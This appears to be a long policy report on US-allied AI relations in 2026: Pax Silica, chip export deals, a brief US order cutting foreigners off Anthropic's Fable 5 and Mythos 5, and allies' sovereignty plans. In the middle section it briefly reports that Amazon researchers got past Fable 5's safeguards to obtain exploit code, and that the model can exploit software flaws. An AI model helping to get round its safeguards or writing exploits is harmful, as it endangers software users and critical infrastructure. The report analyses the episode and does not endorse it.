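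On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed another declaration in San Francisco. They agreed to set up five working groups on subjects such as AI adoption, supply chains and protecting technology. The declaration creates no treaty obligations or automatic trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The EU did not sign it.

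### Customers, investors and hosts

Allies and partners also matter because they buy American AI. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025 and the Commerce Department launched that October, carries out the Action Plan's proposal to sell complete packages of American technology abroad. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, a package includes chips, models, data systems, security software and cloud services. A foreign health ministry could then buy a working system from one group of companies instead of choosing each part separately and perhaps picking a Chinese one.

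Companies in approved groups get faster decisions on export licences and priority for government credit, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. Groups could apply from April to June 2026, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. That shows interest among American sellers, but not that foreign governments will buy.

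The American AI Exports Program follows from the idea of an ecosystem lead. William Kimmitt, the official in charge of trade promotion, said that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). The EU alone has said it will buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under its trade agreement with Washington (Newswav, *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*).

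The Gulf states are customers, investors and hosts. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, equal to nearly a tenth of the current capacity of all American data centres. Press reports said that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with about four-fifths going to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to tighten its rules against passing technology on to others.

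Saudi Arabia made a similar bargain. Nvidia agreed to sell an initial 18,000 Blackwell chips to Humain, a new state-owned AI company, while a Saudi data-centre firm promised to invest $20 billion in the United States.

These agreements give American companies money, land and cheap energy at a time when electricity is hard to obtain at home. They also put valuable computers under other governments' jurisdiction, which worried supporters of strict control during the Biden administration. The Trump administration addressed this risk partly by releasing chips slowly. In November 2025, it approved sales equivalent to up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to Humain and G42, the Emirati company building the Abu Dhabi site. That was far below the 500,000 a year that press reports had mentioned for the UAE alone.

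### How these partnerships differ from a defence alliance

Pax Silica's signatories promise to cooperate on trade, technology and "economic and national security", but not to defend one another, unlike NATO's members, who promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Pax Silica is also a political declaration, which a government can withdraw from much more easily than a treaty.

Shared values and existing defence treaties did not determine who became a member. Kazakhstan, which belongs to a Russian-led military alliance, signed in June 2026. Canada, a founding member of NATO that helps the United States defend North American airspace, is only an observer. Qatar and the UAE, both monarchies, joined before most of Europe's democracies.

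What a country can supply, buy or finance explains Pax Silica's membership better, but politics still plays a part. The criticisms in Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* include inconsistent membership, with Canada and Mexico left out. Canada has important minerals and Mexico assembles many servers for American data centres, so a purely economic selection would have included both.

According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, the White House now judges partners by how they can help the United States win the AI race. Helping doesn't guarantee them privileged treatment. European governments joined Pax Silica in the same month that American restrictions kept them from using some of the strongest models.

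### Could economic networks replace alliances?

The political scientists Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, who wrote the CSIS essay, think AI favours a strategy of restraint. Supporters of restraint, a school of thought in American foreign policy, believe the United States is already very secure and should avoid distant wars and the alliances that could draw it into them.

They argue that because the United States has nuclear weapons and a favourable location, China's progress in AI threatens it only if the gap between them grows large enough to endanger the American homeland. They doubt that this will happen and expect several centres of AI power. They also think that AI will change economic power most of all, so access to capital, energy and supply chains matters more than military commitments abroad.

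Lonergan and Jensen want the United States to invest domestically as much as possible, but they accept that it cannot easily bring all chipmaking home. They therefore propose replacing traditional political-military alliances with looser networks of states, companies and sovereign wealth funds. Under their plan, Europe would take more responsibility for its own defence, and Washington would rely less on export controls and other economic pressure, which can provoke retaliation such as China's mineral restrictions.

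They also make an argument that is missing from the Pentagon's strategies. If AI allows machines to replace some soldiers and intelligence analysts, the United States could have smaller armed forces and a lower defence budget without losing combat power. One of their examples is a US Air Force programme for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. But a drone still needs a base within range of its target, so the United States may still need allies to provide airfields even if drones replace pilots.

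Restraint fits the AI race only if the race has no decisive winner, because someone who expected the leader to gain power over everyone else could not be as relaxed about Chinese progress. The essay is therefore good evidence that a person can take AI seriously and want fewer military commitments, but it does not link those commitments to a belief in coming American dominance. It also criticises Trump for raids abroad, trade barriers and hostility to immigration, which it argues will weaken American AI. In September 2025, for example, immigration officers detained more than 300 South Korean workers at a battery factory under construction in Georgia, one of the foreign investments that the government had been seeking.

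Taiwan is the hardest case for this strategy. An investment agreement cannot stop an invasion or a blockade, and a war could destroy the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips. Many Taiwanese regard those factories as a "silicon shield", because the world's dependence on them gives China a reason not to attack and the United States a reason to help. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that half of the chips Americans need from Taiwan should come from factories in the United States. Taiwan's government rejected a 50–50 split. The less Taiwan trusts American protection, the more reason it has to keep its best technology at home as a shield, even though the technology is most exposed to China there.

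Countries can also restrict supplies to a friendly country. In 2019, during a dispute over forced labour in the Second World War, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea, although both countries were American allies. South Korean companies kept their factories running, but they and their government began looking for other suppliers, and Japan did not fully restore normal treatment until 2023.

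Suppliers are unlikely to cut off the United States completely, because they depend on it too. About 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 came from customers in North America, and ASML cannot build its EUV machines without light sources made in San Diego. A worried supplier is more likely to delay a factory, keep its newest process at home or refuse to join the next round of export controls. These steps would do the supplier little harm but could still slow American companies.

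Recent American agreements in the Gulf also suggest that partners want protection as well as trade. In autumn 2025, Trump signed an order promising to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. That November, the United States and Saudi Arabia announced both an AI partnership and a defence agreement during the Saudi crown prince's visit. The Gulf's new data centres are within range of Iranian missiles, so the more computing power American companies place there, the more the United States will have to defend.

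## US control over allies' access to the strongest AI models

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two of the world's most capable AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It treated British and Japanese users the same as Chinese ones. Ten days before the ban, Anthropic had announced that it would share an earlier Mythos model with organisations in more than 15 countries.

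### How allies got access before June

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could outperform people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It kept the model off general sale and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing important software before attackers obtain similar tools. Most of these early partners were American, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, could also test the model. The institute found that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments wanted to learn from its work. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security* (2026) quotes the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, on plans to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada.

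On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Many maintain software for power, water, healthcare or communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations were in countries including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Anthropic had worked with the US government on the expansion, but it did not yet need a licence to share the model abroad.

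Trump issued an executive order on frontier models the same day. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that he had delayed an earlier version because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The final order invites companies to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release and to work with officials on choosing "trusted partners" for early access. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the US government would see each model before any trusted partner did, even a favoured ally.

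A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both built on the same model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

### The order of 12 June

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, the law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality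 in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick did not explain the security concern in the letter, but an official told reporters that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. The White House was also worried that China might gain access to the model, according to RANE (2026).

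The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

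If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique in Amazon's report gave China nothing it could not get from a Chinese model. Officials may have feared that someone would find a more serious bypass next, which would have been a better reason for caution. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

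Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes two other explanations in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Some people thought that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. Others saw the order as a new stage in Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models.

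The South Korean explanation would matter most for alliances, because it would mean Washington objected to an ally's company having the model at all. But the safeguard explanation fits the outcome better, since the government lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The quarrel with the Pentagon may still help explain why officials acted so abruptly.

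### Is using a model over the internet an export?

US export controls usually apply to things that leave the country, but they also cover "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States. Fable 5 is a closed model, so an engineer in Toronto who asks it to check code gets an answer from Anthropic's servers but not the model itself.

The Commerce Department had long held that this kind of remote use was not an export, and said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Even Biden's Diffusion Rule restricted only the weights of models. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

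The government's best argument is probably that foreign users could distil the models. The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts that this is enough. Export rules exempt compiled programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a controlled release. The government could instead argue that some individual answers are controlled technology, such as instructions needed to build a restricted item. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

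Lutnick also justified a ban on foreigners from every country by relying on a rule about military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but it calls it unprecedented to extend the rule to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. An order limited to the countries named in the rule would have been easier to defend in court and would have spared allies, at least formally.

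Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the evidence on 18 June. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had followed the required consultation process. Five days later, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week after that, so the court had little time to rule.

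Kessler told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary export licences. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which is faster and does not require their formal approval. The Commerce Department could therefore cut off dozens of allies without the consent of the State Department, which is responsible for relations with them.

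### Britain and the G7 ask for an exception

Britain had a strong case for special treatment. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, as Anthropic noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British people and companies. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* quotes a source who said there was "zero chance" of one. An American official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (reposted by Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for the whole world than for Britain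 alone.

The leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised with Lutnick the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme that would have given selected countries or companies access to American frontier models, diplomats told Reuters (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The issue was urgent partly because cybersecurity experts feared that a model like Mythos could help attackers break into banks' systems. Several banks were early users of Mythos, but no European bank had access.

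The Europeans appealed to American interests. French president Emmanuel Macron said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment, as Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen pointed out that American and European financial systems are interconnected, so weak defences in Europe could also hurt the United States. Sources quoted by The National (2026) said that trusted partners should exchange innovations if Washington did not want China to catch up.

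These arguments did not lead to an immediate exception. The leaders promised closer coordination and asked officials to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Macron said only that he expected progress on access in the coming weeks.

### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. The first, on 26 June, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), and all of them were American. The permission also covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American company but not at a French one.

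On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public in the United States and abroad | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
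| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 American organisations |
| 1 July | The public in the United States and abroad | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |
| 10 September | The public, in an updated version | Approved partners, including the EU's cybersecurity agency |

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing future models, and report malicious activity. Its new classifier blocks the technique Amazon found in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lutnick's letter contains no promise to allied users. In a passage quoted by Spencer Fane, the Commerce Department kept the right to consider "reimposing a license requirement, should circumstances change". The letter sets out no criteria for doing so and gives neither the company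 nor its customers a right to notice or appeal.

OpenAI limited its next release at the government's request, without a licensing order. It showed officials its GPT-5.6 models beforehand, and on 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to release the models more widely within weeks.

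The difference between the two companies may have more to do with cooperation than with their models' abilities, since Anthropic had reportedly refused to delay its release and OpenAI agreed. Kessler said in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the process in Trump's executive order. The process is still formally voluntary, but a company that declines to take part now has reason to expect an order like the one Anthropic received. Foreign customers have no part in these negotiations, even though the outcome affects when they can use a new model.

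### The EU, NATO and the position in December

The EU waited longest for Mythos. In early June, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure and how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The American order then interrupted the talks. ENISA lost its access, though some early users, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

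The dispute was still unresolved when NATO leaders prepared to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. American agencies had been testing Mythos for both cyber defence and espionage, and in one government test it found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. A NATO member without such a model would have to defend its networks against attackers who might soon have one. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that the alliance needed to adapt. Even so, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) predicted that the official programme would barely mention the subject. Washington was using Project Glasswing and direct talks, rather than NATO's institutions, to decide who got access.

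ENISA finally received Mythos 5 in September, and the European Commission confirmed this on the 10th. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI moved much faster, and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

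The American order accounts for only 18 days of ENISA's wait of more than three months. Some of the remaining delay may also have come from the US government, because Anthropic was still coordinating foreign access with it in July, and some may have come from the talks over terms. The EU gained leverage on 2 August, when the Commission became able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. A Commission spokesperson quoted by IAPP had said in the spring that it would use these powers to obtain Mythos if necessary. The Commission has not said whether this affected the outcome.

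Other cooperation continued. In August, security ministers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States listed AI and national security among their shared priorities in the *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026).

By December 2026, foreign customers could again buy Anthropic's strongest generally available model, by then Fable 5.2. The Mythos models remained limited to approved organisations. Allies had regained most of the access they had lost in June, but they had no public guarantee of keeping it.

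### Pressure on allies or a side effect?

Trump's view of the race somewhat supports the idea that he meant to keep the best models from allies. "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," he told Axios in an interview published around the time the controls ended. The remark is consistent with Axios' account, in which the White House judges allies by how much they help in the race. Fortune (2026) reported that after the partial release on 26 June, a Commerce Department spokesman said the government had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI".

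Trump's remark is weak evidence that he cut America's allies off to stay ahead. He went on to say that Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially" and criticised Britain for not using its North Sea energy, which shows that he sees the allies as falling behind through their own mistakes.

A government using access to the models to pressure allies would normally ask for something in return. In the Gulf, Washington linked chips to investment and security rules, and the National Security Strategy offers better access to technology to allies that spend more on defence. There is no sign that Washington asked Britain, France or the EU for anything similar in June. Lutnick's conditions applied to Anthropic, and officials preferred lifting the ban for everyone to rewarding a close ally. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return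 Fable 5 to general release "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026).

The restriction lasted only 18 days, which also counts against the idea that officials planned to monopolise the technology. If they had believed that Fable 5 could help bring a decisive strategic advantage, they would have had little reason to restore worldwide access in exchange for a better filter and some promises from its developer.

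The choice of legal tool may explain much of the harm to allies. Americans could have used Amazon's technique as easily as foreigners, so a ban on foreigners was an odd response to a faulty safeguard. But the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and Trump had just ruled out mandatory licensing. Export law was available, and it works by treating foreigners differently from Americans. An agency with the power to suspend an unsafe product could have dealt with the safeguard without singling out allies.

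Officials intended to put American national security ahead of allies' needs. They wanted time to protect American government systems, refused exemptions, and restored Mythos 5 to American organisations before any foreign ones. However, a government could have the same priorities without believing in an AI race. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation needed to respond to a shared emergency, such as a financial crash involving AI, and so does not make the United States better prepared for one.

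The order also damaged a kind of lead the administration says it wants, in which allies build on American technology. The AI Action Plan had called for this less than a year earlier. Froman compares American control over frontier models to China's control over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz, and expects some countries to prefer weaker models that nobody can take away. Developers of Chinese open-weight models would be among the main beneficiaries. Belief in a race could justify either restricting the best models to protect them from Chinese hackers or selling them to as many allies as possible to keep Chinese competitors from winning those markets.

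Even if Washington did not set out to put pressure on allies, its control over their access to the strongest models gives it a means of doing so, which it has already used once. In response, Omran Sharaf, who handles science and technology at the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry, told Axios that trusted partners should help to shape such controls and not have them "imposed". The EU is preparing for talks with Washington that will probably cover frontier models, chip supplies and cybersecurity together. Ahead of the talks, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation", which suggests that Brussels thinks Washington might ask for changes to European rules in return for access.

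## How allies respond to dependence on American AI

European officials use the term "kill switch" for one country's power to turn off technology that another depends on. For years they worried about this as a hypothetical risk, mostly to fighter jets and payment systems. In June 2026, a US order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) the order showed that technology sovereignty "was never abstract".

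An ally that expects the United States to lead in AI has four main choices. It can align closely with Washington in return for access, build its own capacity, pool capacity with other middle powers, or buy from several suppliers, including Chinese developers of open-weight models. Most governments combine these. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica and work with American technology where they could, but added, "we'll build around what we can't".

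### Measuring AI sovereignty

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose a way to measure how far a country controls its own AI. They use two fractions, each between 0 and 1:

- the compute a country controls, divided by all the compute it uses;
- the number of its own frontier models, divided by all the frontier models it uses, counted separately for each generation of models.

Suppose a country controls 20 units of compute and rents another 80 from American cloud companies. Its score for compute is 20/100, or 0.2. If Washington cut off the rented compute, the country would lose four-fifths of its capacity, but its score would rise to 1. A high score can mean that a country is independent or merely has very little AI, so Clancy and Naugle measure national power separately, by total compute and by the number of frontier models in the newest generation, the last three generations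 and all generations.

They compare AI to air power. A country that flies from a borrowed airfield can lose access to it, and one that buys its aircraft abroad always depends on the seller. They also map how shortages of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers limit a country's growth in AI. The country invests in more of whatever it lacks, but some of these take longer to arrive than others, so a country with plenty of chips may have to leave them idle until it has enough power. Foreign suppliers let a country grow beyond its domestic limits but increase its dependence.

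The model is a diagram of causes and effects that doesn't estimate their strength, so it cannot predict how much a given investment would increase sovereignty. It also leaves unclear whether a German data centre full of American chips counts as sovereign. The comparison with aircraft suggests that it doesn't. But if Washington stopped selling chips to Germany, the installed ones would keep working for years, whereas the online model Fable 5 became unavailable in an evening. A locally controlled data centre with foreign chips therefore gives some protection against a sudden cut-off, as long as it has an AI model to run.

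### Aligning with Washington

An ally that aligns closely with the United States spends little on research and construction, because American companies develop the models. The US government usually wants something in return, such as investment, purchases or matching export controls. Its main offer is the American AI Exports Program, which sells complete packages of American technology. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) suggests that the programme could become a significant part of US diplomacy on AI.

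Aligning with the United States protects an ally against falling behind. It would also be the most useful choice if the American lead became very large, because no other supplier's models would be an adequate substitute. But it does not protect the ally against Washington itself.

Britain has tried harder than most allies to align itself with the United States. In September 2025 it signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, and American companies promised £31 billion of investment in Britain around the same time. Washington suspended the deal that December because of disagreements over trade. Britain also lost access under the June order, even though it had played an early role in testing Mythos. Japan and South Korea lost access too, despite the large investments they had promised in the United States.

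By Clancy and Naugle's measures, an ally that aligns closely with the United States gains total AI power but controls a smaller share of it. The more its companies and ministries build on American models, the more losing access to them later would hurt it.

### Building at home

Europe's main construction project is a set of AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running models. The EU opened bidding for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four will have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three will have at least 100,000.

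Together, the seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips. If each chip performed about two and a half times as well as an H100, as Nvidia's newer chips do, the sites would equal about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimates imply that SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone already has the equivalent of about 1.2 million. Europe has only 5% of the world's AI compute, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, so the gigafactories would be a large addition, but they would not bring it level with the United States.

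McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reported that the EU puts the total investment in the gigafactories at about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. The EU has committed only about €1 billion, which participating states must at least match, so firm public money makes up roughly 7% of the total. Another €4 billion depends on an EU budget for the years after 2027 that governments have yet to agree on.

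According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), governments will support the sites by promising in advance to buy computing time, not by paying for construction. The EU's share cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure. If that infrastructure cost €3 billion, the EU would buy at most €510 million of computing time, and member states would have to buy at least as much. Private investors must finance the site up front and find customers for the rest of its capacity.

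Those customers may be the companies that Europe wants to depend on less. The tender lets large cloud providers from outside Europe reserve capacity as "anchor customers", and the services they sell using that capacity may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. American, British, Japanese and Indian companies can also take part in the bids, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026). Europe could therefore end up with more data centres but little more control over its AI.

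Running costs are another weakness. McNeil cites a European Commission report from June that found electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. The Commission also expected European businesses and public authorities to keep relying on American AI providers.

The schedule has already slipped from the original bid deadline of 12 November. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported that bids for one part of the tender were due on 3 December, and that the EU had moved the deadline for the other to 4 February 2027 to give governments more time to commit money. EuroHPC JU (2026), in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites to be running within 18 months. On that timetable, the sites may not be running until the second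 half of 2028.

Building data centres at home protects a country from a supplier's decisions, but it also gives an enemy targets there. Clancy and Naugle note that on 1 March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which contributed to outages across the region. Nokia and four other companies want to build one gigafactory spread across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Several smaller sites are harder to knock out than one large one, but three of those countries border Russia.

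Other allies have also announced much more than they have built. The table lists some of their main public plans and examples of what already works.

| Ally | Announced | Examples already working |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Up to seven gigafactories for about €30 billion | JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips |
| United Kingdom | Twenty times more public AI compute by 2030 (January 2025), up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit (2025) | Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips |
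| Canada | C$2 billion for AI compute (2024) and about C$926 million more for public AI infrastructure (November 2025) | A commercial AI data centre run by the telecoms company Telus in Quebec |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by 2030 (November 2024) | ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer with 6,128 Nvidia chips |
| South Korea | About ₩10 trillion for AI in the 2026 budget, and a plan to obtain more than 260,000 Nvidia chips (October 2025) | Large models from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage |

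JUPITER is among the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But scientists also use it for much besides AI, and the planned gigafactories would together have at least 25 times as many chips. Europe's next supercomputer of this class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027.

Much of Canada's AI funding pays for computing that foreign companies help to provide. In 2024 the government promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power, which the company planned to get from a data centre in Ontario run by CoreWeave, an American firm. This arrangement kept the data and a Canadian developer in the country, but left an American company in control of an important part of the computing supply.

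Japan has gone further down the supply chain than the others. Much of its ¥10 trillion is for chipmaking, including Rapidus, which produced prototype advanced transistors in Hokkaido in 2025 and plans mass production in 2027. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will depend less on Taiwan for manufacturing, but it would still need Dutch lithography machines. Rapidus would also have to persuade AI chip designers to become customers.

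South Korea has focused on building its own models. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to compete to build a national foundation model. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Developers everywhere reuse existing components to save time and money, as Naver did, so a government that wants a model to be its own has to be strict about what developers reuse.

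### What the June shutdown changed

All the national plans in the table predate June 2026, and so does the EU's plan for gigafactories. In February 2025 the EU announced a programme to raise €20 billion for up to five of them, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. It adopted the legal framework in early 2026. The tender opened seven weeks after the shutdown, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, justified it by citing the growing need for computing power as AI advances.

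The Commission also presented a wider technology sovereignty package in June. Virkkunen said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems (Chavez, 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*). The shutdown probably didn't prompt the package, since legislation on this scale takes many months to prepare. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* attributes it to alarm that the White House might one day cut off critical services.

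The shutdown made the case for these plans more persuasive. Semafor's *US Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* describes European leaders, including a prominent figure on the French far right, as united in calling for the continent's own frontier models. Funding these models is much harder than agreeing on the need for them. France's Mistral runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU, but McNeil reports that it has not kept pace with OpenAI or China's DeepSeek.

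### Pooling with other middle powers

Countries that cannot afford a frontier programme alone could share one. The EU and participating countries already buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC JU, the EU body running the gigafactory tender. Pooling spreads the cost and gives members more weight in negotiations with American companies. According to Reiners (2026) in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, the EU and Canada are looking for ways to strengthen their bargaining position and explore alternatives to American AI.

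The main drawback of pooling is slow decision-making. Every member wants jobs and data centres at home, and each may hope the others will pay. A pool can also break up if Washington offers one member better terms than the rest. Even a pool that lasts will have to buy most of its AI chips from American companies. Middle powers could share a model more easily than a supply chain, because they can train it once and then copy it.

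So far, allies have cooperated more on rules than on machines. On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six countries to sign as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

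The signatories of Macron's Paris Call promise to develop a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive test results, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), China, Google, Meta and the United States did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

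Shared test results under the Paris Call could help allies learn more about models they did not build, but the call does not promise them access to those models. American companies can agree to cooperate with foreign governments, but a US export order would override that cooperation, as one did in June.

Developers that signed also promised to maintain ways to shut their models down. This is a sensible precaution against dangerous AI, but a shutdown would cut off customers as suddenly as a government order would. A hospital or bank that wanted to be safe from both would need a second model ready to take over.

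### Chinese open-weight models as insurance

For allies that want a second AI model alongside an American one, the cheapest option may be Chinese. Once a French ministry, for example, has copied an open-weight model onto its own servers, neither the American nor the Chinese government can take it back. The ministry doesn't pay the developer for access, but it does need chips, engineers and security checks to run the model.

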